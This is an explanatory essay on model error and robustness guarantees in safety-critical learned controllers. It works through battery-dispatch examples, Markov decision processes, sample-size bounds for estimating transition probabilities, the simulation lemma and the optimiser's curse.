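# Why robustness matters in safety-critical learned control

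## Learned controllers and the models behind them

A learned controller repeatedly chooses actions using a rule fitted to data or trained in a simulator. It can decide when a battery charges, how fast a fund sells a holding, how much of a drug a patient gets, or how hard a motor turns a robot's joint. Engineers call an application safety-critical when a wrong action can injure people or destroy something expensive. The controller depends on a model, which describes how the controlled system responds to each action. Because the model is estimated from limited observations, it is always somewhat wrong. Researchers in control theory, operations research and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which software improves its choices by trial and error) have studied the effects of this error and how to guarantee a certain level of performance despite it.

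### A battery on a tariff

A battery is a good first case because one equation describes most of its physics. In *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026) took a year of records from a commercial building in Portugal with rooftop solar panels and added a simulated 200-kilowatt-hour battery. Electricity there costs €0.09 per kilowatt-hour at night, €0.20 in the late morning and the evening, and €0.10 in between. The battery loses 5 per cent of the energy when charging and another 5 per cent when discharging, so a kilowatt-hour bought at night for €0.09 returns about 0.90 kilowatt-hours, which replaces €0.18 of purchases at peak hours. The controller decides every fifteen minutes how fast to charge or discharge the battery.

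The *state* is the information the controller has at that moment: the charge level, the time of day and of year, the current price, the building's demand and the solar output. The *action* is the charging or discharging power. The *reward* is a number that scores the step, here the negative of the electricity cost. A *transition probability* is the chance of reaching a particular next state, given the present state and the action. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. For the battery, part of the transition is arithmetic, since the new charge level follows from the old one and the action. The next quarter-hour's demand and sunshine are uncertain, so their probabilities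 have to come from data.

A policy's *value* is the total reward it can expect from a given starting state, with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, slightly simplified:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s the starting state, r_t the reward at step t, and γ the *discount factor*, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. The choice of γ can change which trades look profitable. Suppose the battery buys power for 9 cents at ten at night and saves 18 cents by using it at six the next evening, 80 steps later. At γ = 0.99, that saving is worth about 8 cents at the time of purchase, less than the 9 cents paid, so the best trade of the day looks like a loss. At γ = 0.999, the value Hussain and colleagues chose, it is worth nearly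 17 cents.

### Three ways to build one

The oldest method is to write down a model, estimate its unknown parts from data, and have a solver find the best actions for it. Hussain and colleagues used a crude estimate, assuming that tomorrow's demand and sunshine would equal today's. The solver then fixed a whole day's schedule, which the battery followed without correction. Perfect knowledge of each day would have cut the bill by 24.6 per cent, and this method captured 99.2 per cent of that saving. (These ratios are safer to use than the published euro amounts, which imply a bill larger than the building's stated consumption could produce even at the peak price.) The daily forecast errors hardly reduced the saving, probably because the tariff bands never change and determine most of the schedule. The planner and the benchmark used the same battery equations, so the result shows that the method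 tolerates a bad forecast, but not whether it would tolerate a bad model of the battery.

In a simulator, the software tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy. Practitioners often call this method "model-free" because the software isn't given transition probabilities, but the simulator is itself a model, and the policy is fitted to it. Hussain and colleagues trained a battery controller this way for 500,000 steps on a replay of 2023, about fourteen passes through the data. The building's bill was roughly 4 per cent higher than it would have been with no battery. The controller failed on the same year it had trained on, so the problem was the training rather than model error. The researchers suspect the state description, the reward and the small amount of data.

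A second battery example comes closer to a real mismatch. In *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) trained a controller for a 10 megawatt-hour grid battery on New York prices from 2018 and 2019. Their simulator has equations for voltage, heat and ageing, but they say it is not a validated "digital twin", meaning a simulator checked against a particular plant. They then tested the controller on prices from the spring of 2020, when the daily gap between cheap and expensive hours had shrunk to 27.8 per cent of its training-period average. Profit per two-week window was $18.04, compared with $30.59 in the weeks before the pandemic restrictions. Profit for a planner that used the same forecasts and allowed for battery wear fell by nearly the same proportion, from $36.77 to $22.94, so most of the drop probably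 reflects a market with less to earn. The test also changed only the prices and kept the simulated battery the same.

A utility may hold years of logs of what its operators did and what happened next, and *offline* (or *batch*) reinforcement learning fits a policy to such logs without any further trial. The standard algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each pair of state and action. For each logged step, it moves the estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Q-learning never computes transition probabilities, but *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that on a fixed batch it converges to the optimal values of an MDP whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in the batch. If operators discharged a half-full battery on four logged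 evenings and demand jumped on three of them, the controller acts as though demand jumps with probability 0.75. If no operator ever tried an action in a given state, its value in this MDP is whatever number the programmer used to initialise the estimate.

The proof covers problems small enough for a table with one entry per state and action. With neural networks, the hidden model is harder to write down and may be worse. In simulated robot tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues found that the value estimates became unstable or diverged. A controller that learns only from a fixed dataset can't correct itself by visiting the states it overrates, as it could if it kept operating.

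Even estimating an existing policy's value from recorded data involves a model. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) builds on a 1988 proof by Richard Sutton about temporal-difference learning, the usual method. In its basic linear form, the method converges on a fixed batch of data to the policy's exact value under the model that best fits the batch. This value is called the "certainty equivalence estimate", and *certainty equivalence* generally means acting as if the estimated model were exactly true. All three ways of building a controller do this, or something close to it, unless the designer takes steps to prevent it.

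### Mismatch, robustness, guarantee

The *nominal model* is the single model for which the designer or the algorithm optimises the policy. It can be a set of equations, a simulator or a table of frequencies. *Model mismatch* is any difference between the nominal model and the system on which the policy runs. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists simulator error, a drifting environment, unexpected disturbances and deliberate attacks among the causes of mismatch. Too few observations or a missing variable can also cause it.

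*Robustness* has two meanings in the literature. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, take the policy that is optimal for the approximate model, run it on the true system, and measure how far it falls short of the best policy there. In the Portuguese case that shortfall is about 0.8 per cent of the achievable saving, and if anything less, because the benchmark was computed with each day's demand known in advance, which is impossible for a real policy. Classical robust control, as they point out, starts from a family of models and looks for one controller that does well enough on all of them. It aims for robustness by design, whereas a certainty-equivalent policy can be robust in the first sense merely because model errors happen to matter little in that problem. Both meanings concern how much performance remains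 when the model does not match the system, and "robustness" has that broad sense from here on.

A *guarantee* is a bound on performance that someone can state before the controller runs. For example, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), a working paper from Imperial College London, uses past observations to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region. A battery's owner could then say, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that the expected saving will not fall below a stated sum.

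A clean test record is weaker than a safety guarantee. Chen, Kuo and Ou added a filter that blocks physically infeasible actions from their controller, and they observed no breach of the limits on how fast power may change. Without the filter and its backup, they counted about 23 breaches per training run in the 2020 test. They still decline to call the absence of breaches a safety guarantee, because they observed it only in the scenarios they ran. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) similarly distinguishes methods that encourage safe behaviour, for instance by penalising dangerous actions, from methods that certify it.

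Even a certificate holds only under certain conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a quantitative guarantee by three components: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the model against the specification. If the model is wrong in a way the analysis did not allow for, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the real system is safe. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) calls this a fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis. A guarantee that accounts for model error therefore replaces the strong assumption that the model is true with the weaker assumption that the truth lies somewhere in a specified set.

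### Wrong dynamics and disturbed observations

Suppose the battery has aged and now loses 15 per cent on each trip instead of 5. The controller reads the charge level correctly, but its actions no longer have the effects the model predicts. Now suppose the battery is fine but the meter is faulty and shows 60 per cent when the true level is 40. The model of the battery is still right, but the policy picks an action that is sensible for a charge of 60 per cent, not 40.

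*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises the difference between disturbed observations and uncertain transitions. In its disturbed-observation problem, an adversary alters what the controller sees, but what happens next still depends on the true state. For example, a car that relies on a slightly wrong GPS position may hit a wall. In a robust MDP (an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities in place of a single one), the controller sees the true state but the transition probabilities are uncertain. Disturbed observations also change which policies are best. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that picks one definite action per state. Zhang and colleagues construct a case with disturbed observations in which choosing at random beats every such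 policy, and show that there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

Robustness to errors in the transition model does not guarantee robustness to errors in observations, or vice versa. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot policy that relied on camera images. It kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity they tried, but only 33 per cent under the heaviest image blur. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) also include uncertainty in actions and rewards. The case for guarantees against model error mainly concerns transitions. Observation and model errors overlap when a faulty meter also supplied the historical records, because its errors will have corrupted the transitions estimated from them.

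### The argument for guarantees

The case for building guarantees into safety-critical controllers comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Data are limited, so the estimated model is wrong.
2. Optimisation can turn small errors in the model into large losses.
3. In safety-critical work, failure costs too much for anyone to learn from it by trial.
4. Methods exist that bound the loss at an acceptable price.
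5. Therefore such systems need guarantees against model error.

Nilim and El Ghaoui made most of this argument in an early paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Their premises were that people must estimate transition probabilities from data, that errors in these estimates may have a huge impact on the solution, and that protecting against them requires almost no extra computation. Some of these premises are more secure than others, and each is examined below.

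Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes exact knowledge of the transition probabilities as a requirement that often cannot be met in practice. The open question is how wrong the model is, and where.

The conclusion follows only if large losses are likely enough in the systems at issue, but Premise 2 states only that they can occur. Grand-Clément notes that value depends on the transition probabilities in a rather complicated way, so a policy that is good for the estimated probabilities may or may not be good for slightly different ones. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. But the Portuguese planner lost under 1 per cent of its saving by using a very crude forecast.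 Zhou and colleagues cite a result that, for a standard class of linear control problems, the loss shrinks with the square of the error once the model is close enough.

Premise 3 fails for a building's battery, where a bad year costs money and the owner can switch it off. It has to hold for transmission grids, patients and aircraft, though perhaps not for every decision within those.

The "price" in premise 4 has at least two parts. Nilim and El Ghaoui meant computing time. The other part is lost performance. *A General Safety Framework* warns that cautious bounds on model error shrink the set of states that count as safe, which gives the controller less freedom to act. The methods also bound the loss only for errors inside the set of models that the designer thought plausible. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could still be wrong if the harmful errors lie outside that set,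 or if monitoring and a simple backup controller would have prevented the same failures with less computing time and less lost performance.

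## How small samples produce model error

Engineers usually estimate transition probabilities by counting transitions in a log or an experiment. A few simple formulas give the number of observations needed for a chosen accuracy. For large models and rare events, that number can exceed what a plant could record in its lifetime.

### Counting transitions

In the earlier battery example, three jumps in demand on four logged evenings gave a jump the probability 0.75. In general, if a pair of state and action occurs n times in the log, the estimated probability of a next state s′ is its share of the n:

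$$\widehat{P}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{count}(s,a,s')}{n}$$

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, define their empirical model this way. The estimate would be right on average over many logs, but the designer has only one. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, give the example of five throws of a possibly loaded die in which one face never comes up. The probability of that face estimated by counting is zero, but a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) shows only that, at 90 per cent confidence, the true probability is between 0 and 0.55.

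### The error in a whole distribution

A state usually has several possible next states, and the model's estimated probability can be wrong for each of them. The *L1 error* is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities. If the true probabilities of five next states are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the estimates from counts are 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0, the L1 error is 0.20. It can't exceed 2. Half the L1 error is the total variation distance, which equals the largest error in the model's probability for any group of next states. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure for planning with an estimated model. An L1 error of 0.5 can therefore mean that the model gives a 5 per cent chance of reaching a bad state when the true chance is 30 per cent.

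Tsachy Weissman and co-authors proved the usual bound on this error in 2003, and Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate it. With n independent samples and S possible next states, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\|\widehat{P}-P\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{2^S-2}{\delta}}$$

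The term 2^S − 2 counts groups of next states. If the L1 error is at least ε, then some group's observed frequency exceeds its true probability by at least ε/2. For any one group, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of this by e^(−nε²/2). There are 2^S groups, but the empty group and the group of all states always have the correct frequency, so they can be left out. Adding the bounds for the remaining groups and solving for ε gives the formula.

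With five next states and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the bound is ln 600, or about 6.4. The bound is then about 0.51 at n = 50, 0.16 at n = 500 and 0.05 at n = 5,000, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

These are worst-case figures. If the five next states are equally likely, the average L1 error at n = 50 is about 0.22, less than half the bound. The result that Mardia and colleagues restate also has a sharper version for lopsided distributions. When one next state has a probability of 99 per cent, this version requires less than half as many samples for the same accuracy, but the analyst has to know beforehand that the distribution is lopsided. The number of samples needed also grows with the number of possible next states. With 100 next states, an error of 0.05 requires about 57,800 samples of a single pair, up from 5,100 with five. Mardia and colleagues derive tighter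 bounds for cases where the possible outcomes far outnumber the samples.

### A thousand pairs at once

A policy depends on many state-action pairs. If the bound holds for each of 1,000 pairs separately with 95 per cent probability, as many as 50 of them could be expected to violate it. To get 95 per cent confidence that it holds for all of them together, the analyst divides δ, the allowed failure probability, by 1,000. This raises the logarithm in the bound from 6.4 to 13.3, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes roughly 10,600 samples per pair, or over 10 million in all.

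Requiring confidence in all the pairs at once only doubles the number of samples needed for each pair. The total is large because each of the 1,000 pairs needs its own samples. The battery controller acts every fifteen minutes, or about 35,000 times a year, so it would need 300 years to collect 10.6 million samples, even if it visited every pair equally often.

The bound also assumes that the analyst fixed n in advance, but in a running system the number of visits to a state depends on what happened earlier. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) therefore makes the bound hold for every possible number of visits at once, up to a maximum. If the maximum is 20,000 visits per pair, the requirement in the example rises from 10,600 to about 18,600.

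The figure of 10 million samples is probably too pessimistic. Engineers often know part of the model already, such as the battery's next charge level. Meggendorfer and colleagues use this kind of knowledge, for instance by taking no samples for transitions with only one possible outcome or for probabilities that cannot affect the result. They also replace Hoeffding's inequality with intervals designed for counts. Together, these changes cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 100 in their tests.

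Agarwal and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a good policy may not need an accurate model. They prove that planning on the counted model can give a near-optimal policy even when there are too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities meaningfully. A policy depends on expected values, in which many small errors in the probabilities average out. The number of samples per pair in their theorem grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so far fewer samples are needed when a state has thousands of possible successors. This doesn't help much in the small example here. The sample count also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, divided by the square of the tolerated loss. At γ = 0.99, if the designer accepts a loss of a tenth of the maximum possible value, that comes to 10,000 samples per pair, before multiplying by a constant and a logarithm. The proof also assumes a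 sampler that can try any action in any state on request, which historical logs don't provide.

### Events too rare to appear

Suppose that discharging at full power trips a protective relay 1 per cent of the time. The chance that 100 trials contain no trip is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the log contains no trip, a model that estimates probabilities from counts assigns a trip zero probability, and a planner using that model treats a trip as impossible. If each of 1,000 state-action pairs has a 1 per cent hazard and the log has 100 trials of each, about 370 of the pairs will look safe.

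The L1 bound is too coarse for this problem. Even after the 10 million samples, it allows the estimated probability of any single event to be off by 2.5 percentage points, more than twice the probability of the hazard itself.

If an event has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that limit is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and find it accurate even for small samples. At n = 20, it gives a limit of 15 per cent, compared with an exact limit of 14 per cent.

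Eypasch and colleagues, who were surgeons, collected published series of keyhole appendix and gall bladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

The rule of three gives the number of trials needed to test a controller. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is 3 divided by the failure rate. If the claim has to hold for 1,000 state-action pairs at once, the 3 becomes roughly 10, and each pair needs about 100,000 trials without a failure.

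Some statisticians object to using these upper limits in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of them compounds their pessimism. If ten components each have 300 clean trials, each has an upper limit of 1 per cent, and adding the limits gives a failure rate of up to 10 per cent for the ten together. But if every component really failed at 1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be about one in ten trillion. The 95 per cent upper limit on the sum of the ten failure rates is still only 1 per cent.

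*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems (2022)* makes the related argument that conservative limits may backfire when they are used to make a decision. It recommends an informative *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what people knew before the trials and is then updated with the data. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) likewise say in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of such methods for learned controllers, that a prior softens the effect of a finite dataset. A prior keeps the estimate above zero, but someone has to choose it, and two common priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates. After 100 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives an estimate of about 1 per cent, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives about half that. For a hazard that nobody has observed, the estimate may depend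 mostly on an engineer's judgement, and it is better to write that judgement down than to hide it in an estimate of zero.

All of this assumes that somebody thought of the event. For outcomes that nobody listed, the share of the sample made up of outcomes seen exactly once is a nearly unbiased estimate of the total probability of everything not yet seen. I. J. Good published this estimate, and McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* gives a confidence interval for it. If 100 logged evenings include four demand patterns that each occurred only once, the chance that the next evening brings a new pattern is about 4 per cent. The estimate can't be used to predict what the new pattern will be or whether it will be dangerous.

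### Four sources of error

The calculations so far concern *sampling error*, the part of the mismatch that comes from having finitely many observations. More data slowly reduces this error toward zero, but it affects three other sources of error differently.

**Actions absent from the data.** If no operator ever discharged the battery at full power on a winter morning, the counting formula divides zero by zero. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives every next state of an untried pair the interval from 0 to 1, to record that nothing is known. Ten more years of logs from the same operators will leave the count at zero. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out, the policy that collects the data determines what anyone can learn from them. Only data from someone who tries the action will help, and in safety-critical work the operators may have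 had good reason to avoid it. Rarely tried actions are nearly as hard to learn about. If a state comes up once a day and operators choose the action on one visit in a hundred, collecting 10,600 samples takes about 2,900 years.

Misspecification is the error that remains even with unlimited data because the model has the wrong form or lacks a variable. Suppose a battery loses 5 per cent of its energy on warm days and 15 per cent on cold ones, but the state doesn't include temperature. If half the logged days were cold, the estimated loss settles at 10 per cent, which is too high on warm days and too low on cold ones. If the operators used the battery only on warm days, the estimate settles at 5 per cent, and a new policy that also uses it on cold days will lose three times as much energy on those days as the model predicts. Medical records have the same problem when doctors chose treatments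 using information missing from the chart. More data of the same kind makes the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting it. Reducing the error requires recording the temperature or changing the form of the model.

A system can drift after its data are collected, as batteries, pumps and patients do when they age. The standard theory excludes this by assumption. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, for example, take the transition probabilities to be stationary, meaning that they stay the same over time. When the probabilities do change, old records can make estimates worse. Suppose a probability near one half rises by one percentage point every 100 observations. An average over a long window lags behind the current value, while an average over a short one is noisy. The best compromise is a window of about 370 observations, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. Using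 the last 2,000 observations raises the error to about 10 points. Fresh data help, but they must be collected continually, and even then the error never shrinks to zero.

Control engineers were dealing with drift by the 1950s. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) begins its short history of adaptive control with that decade's autopilots, which had to adjust as a high-performance aircraft changed its altitude, speed and configuration. An adaptive controller re-estimates its model while it runs, so it always works from a small recent sample, which reintroduces sampling error.

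The confidence limits in this section cover only sampling error. Designers often use them to choose the alternative models a policy must withstand, but a set of models chosen this way does not account for missing variables or future changes.

### What structured models save

The table needs 10 million samples because it treats every state-action pair as unrelated to the others. In physical systems, the pairs are usually related. For example, a battery's behaviour at 50 per cent charge is good evidence of its behaviour at 51 per cent.

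Linear systems are the best-studied case. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state variables and the control inputs, plus noise:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

Here x is the list of state variables, u the list of inputs and w the noise. The weights in the matrices A and B are the same in every state, so each experiment improves the estimate for all states at once. With d state variables and p inputs, there are d(d + p) weights to learn. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) proves an error bound for estimates from N independent experiments, provided that N is at least 8(d + p) plus a small term for the confidence level. The bound is proportional to the square root of (d + 2p)/N, so it shrinks as N grows.

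A linear model of a system with ten state variables and three inputs has 130 weights. The error bound for this model applies from 175 experiments, although at that point it is too loose to be useful. If the inputs are ten times as strong as the noise, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 in the matrix B takes about 27,000 experiments. A table that splits each variable and each input into only five levels has about 1.2 billion state-action pairs, and it would need thousands of separate samples for each pair.

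Learning a system can take many samples even when the model correctly assumes that it is linear. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) gives the example of a chain of variables, where each variable's next value is half its current value plus half its neighbour's. The input and the noise enter only at the last variable, so hardly any of the signal reaches the far end. In simulation, the number of samples needed seemed to grow exponentially with the length of the chain. The paper also proves that some classes of linear systems require exponentially many samples whatever algorithm the analyst uses. Systems in which inputs or noise directly disturb every variable can be learned from relatively few samples.

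Structure also helps in models with discrete states and probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a Mars rover that receives commands over unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through depends on the rover's position in a known way and on a few unknown channel reliabilities. In their largest rover model, six parameters determine all the unknown probabilities across about 9.6 million transitions. Every observed transition narrows the range of those parameters, which can tighten the estimates even for transitions that never appear in the data. Structure can therefore compensate for an action missing from the logs, whereas collecting more logs of the same kind cannot.

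These savings depend on the structure being right. Lee and colleagues study a controller that assumes the true A and B are combinations of a few known patterns, when in fact no combination fits exactly. They measure *regret*, the total performance lost relative to the best controller for the true system. Early on, the approximate patterns help because the controller has fewer numbers to estimate. In the long run, the misfit adds regret that grows in proportion to the running time, and no amount of data removes it unless the controller also revises the patterns. A rough structure therefore suits a system that has little data or changes quickly, but not a plant that will run unchanged for decades. Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli (2026), in *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set*, study a similar trade-off for an engineer who picks from a short list of candidate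 models, none of which has to be the true one. They find conditions under which using the imperfect list is still better than starting without one.

Data can sometimes expose a wrong structure. In the method of Schnitzer and colleagues, each counted transition restricts the parameters to a range. If no parameter values satisfy all the restrictions, then either the structure is wrong or the sample was very unlucky, which has a probability of at most δ (0.001 in their experiments). Passing the test is weaker evidence that the structure is right, because with few samples the ranges are wide and a wrong structure can easily fit inside them.

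## How model error becomes a bad decision

A wrong transition probability does harm only if it changes the value a planner computes for some policy enough to make the planner choose a worse one. Errors in value build up over the steps of a run. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because the policy with the highest computed value is more likely than the others to be one whose value the model overestimates.

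### From one wrong step to a wrong value

Take a fixed policy. Let P be the matrix of true transition probabilities under that policy, with one row per state, and let V be the list of true values and r the list of expected rewards. Primes mark the estimated model, so P′ and V′ are the estimated probabilities and the values a planner computes from them. If the rewards are known, the value of each state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

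$$V = r + \gamma P V, \qquad V' = r + \gamma P' V'$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first, then adding and subtracting γPV′, gives

$$V - V' = \gamma P\,(V - V') + \gamma\,(P - P')\,V'$$

and collecting the terms in V − V′ gives

$$V - V' = \gamma\,(I - \gamma P)^{-1}(P - P')\,V'$$

The factor (P − P′)V′ is the error from a single step, the difference between the true and the estimated average value of the next state. The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so it adds up these errors over the states the policy actually visits, with later errors counting for less.

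Now suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the L1 error of each row is at most e. The values in V′ then lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). An L1 error of e puts at most e/2 of the probability on the wrong states, so a single-step error is at most e/2 times 1/(1 − γ). Adding up the discounted steps multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ) again:

$$|V(s) - V'(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, e}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

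Researchers call this bound the *simulation lemma*. With e = 0.05, meaning that at most 2.5 per cent of the probability is in the wrong place, the value error at γ = 0.9 is at most 2.25 out of a maximum value of 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 247, which is uninformative because the maximum value is only 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to a 2002 paper on exploration and show why it fails for long horizons. The standard proof lets the model misplace a fresh 2.5 per cent of the probability at every step. After 40 steps it has misplaced all of it, and the proof keeps adding. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which the model and the real system still agree. At least a fraction 1 − e/2 of it survives each step, so after 40 steps at least 36 per cent is left. Their bound, for known rewards, is

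$$|V(s) - V'(s)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e/2)}$$

For e = 0.05, this comes to 1.84 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, 71 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, and about 960 out of 1,000 at the battery controller's γ of 0.999.

Improving on these figures would require extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches them. In one version of that case, a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and has a 2.5 per cent chance per step of breaking down for good. At γ = 0.99, a model with no breakdowns gives the machine a value of 100, while its true value is 29.

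Errors in the estimated rewards do less damage. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a reward error of at most ε changes the value by at most ε/(1 − γ), which has one power of the horizon instead of two. The survey also gives a version of the lemma for a model that is accurate on average over its training data, which is the most that fitting to a log can achieve. This version adds a term to the bound for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data, so a policy that mostly does what the operators did is safer to evaluate.

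### From a wrong value to a worse policy

A planner picks the policy π′ that is best in the estimated model. What matters is how far π′ falls short of the truly best policy π* when both run on the real system. Lobel and Parr split the shortfall into three differences:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi'} = \left(V^{\pi^*} - V'^{\,\pi^*}\right) + \left(V'^{\,\pi^*} - V'^{\,\pi'}\right) + \left(V'^{\,\pi'} - V^{\pi'}\right)$$

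The middle difference is never positive, because π′ is the best policy in the estimated model. The shortfall is therefore at most the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the truly best policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the value of the chosen one. Each is a value error for a single policy, so the shortfall is at most twice the bound on such errors. With e = 0.05, this limit is 3.7 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9 and 142 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99, so even the improved bound is vacuous in the second case.

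Suppose a designer accepts a loss of 10 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, in a problem with 1,000 state-action pairs and five possible next states for each. To guarantee this with the bounds above, the L1 error has to be about 0.001, which takes some 24 million samples of each pair. The analysis by Agarwal and colleagues requires about 150,000, times a constant that their theorem leaves unstated. Much of the apparent sensitivity to long horizons therefore came from weaknesses in the proofs. The number of samples grew with the seventh power of 1/(1 − γ) in a 1999 analysis they cite, and it grows with the third power in theirs. Earlier lower bounds show that the third power is the best possible when the tolerated loss is small.

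The improvement comes partly from a limit on how much the total reward of a run can vary. That variation is the sum of what each step contributes, so the value of the next state can't vary across its whole range at every step. The simulation lemma allows for that much variation.

Yet *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls the lemma's dependence on the horizon "structurally tight" and concludes that improvements must come from how people train the model. This is compatible with the milder result from Agarwal and colleagues, who assume independent samples from the true system, so that errors are random and partly cancel. The simulation lemma covers any error of a given size, including one that points the same way at every step. Misspecification and hazards missing from the log both produce such errors. The milder result is the better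 guide for sampling error in frequently tried actions.

### The optimiser's curse

The analysis by Agarwal and colleagues has to account for the fact that the chosen policy depends on the same random errors as the model that evaluates it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the consequence for decisions in general. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the analyst picks the highest, which overstates the option's value by 0.85σ on average. The average overstatement is 0.56σ with two options, 1.03σ with four and 1.54σ with ten.

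The effect does not depend on normal noise or equal options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write v for true values and v̂ for estimates, c for the chosen option and b for the truly best one. Then

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The left inequality holds because b is at least as good as c, and the right one because c has the highest estimate. The last expression is zero on average because the estimate for b is unbiased. The average overstatement for the chosen option is therefore at least zero, and it is positive whenever noise can change the choice.

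The overstatement shrinks when the options really differ in value, though by less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. With three options whose values are one σ apart, the average overstatement is 0.54σ, not 0.22σ as first printed, and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At two σ apart, the average overstatement is 0.21σ and the analyst picks the best option 92 per cent of the time.

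Shared errors also reduce overestimation of the chosen option. If a battery planner overestimates tomorrow's demand, its estimates for all charging schedules are off by a similar amount, so their ranking hardly changes. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent and the planner picks the option with the higher estimate, that estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time. If both estimates err together, the chosen one is too high only half the time and right on average.

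A learned controller chooses an action at every step, so its overestimates of reward accumulate. Suppose every state offers two equally good actions, and the designer's estimates of their rewards have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The planner then overestimates the reward at each step by 0.56σ on average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total overestimate over the run is 56σ.

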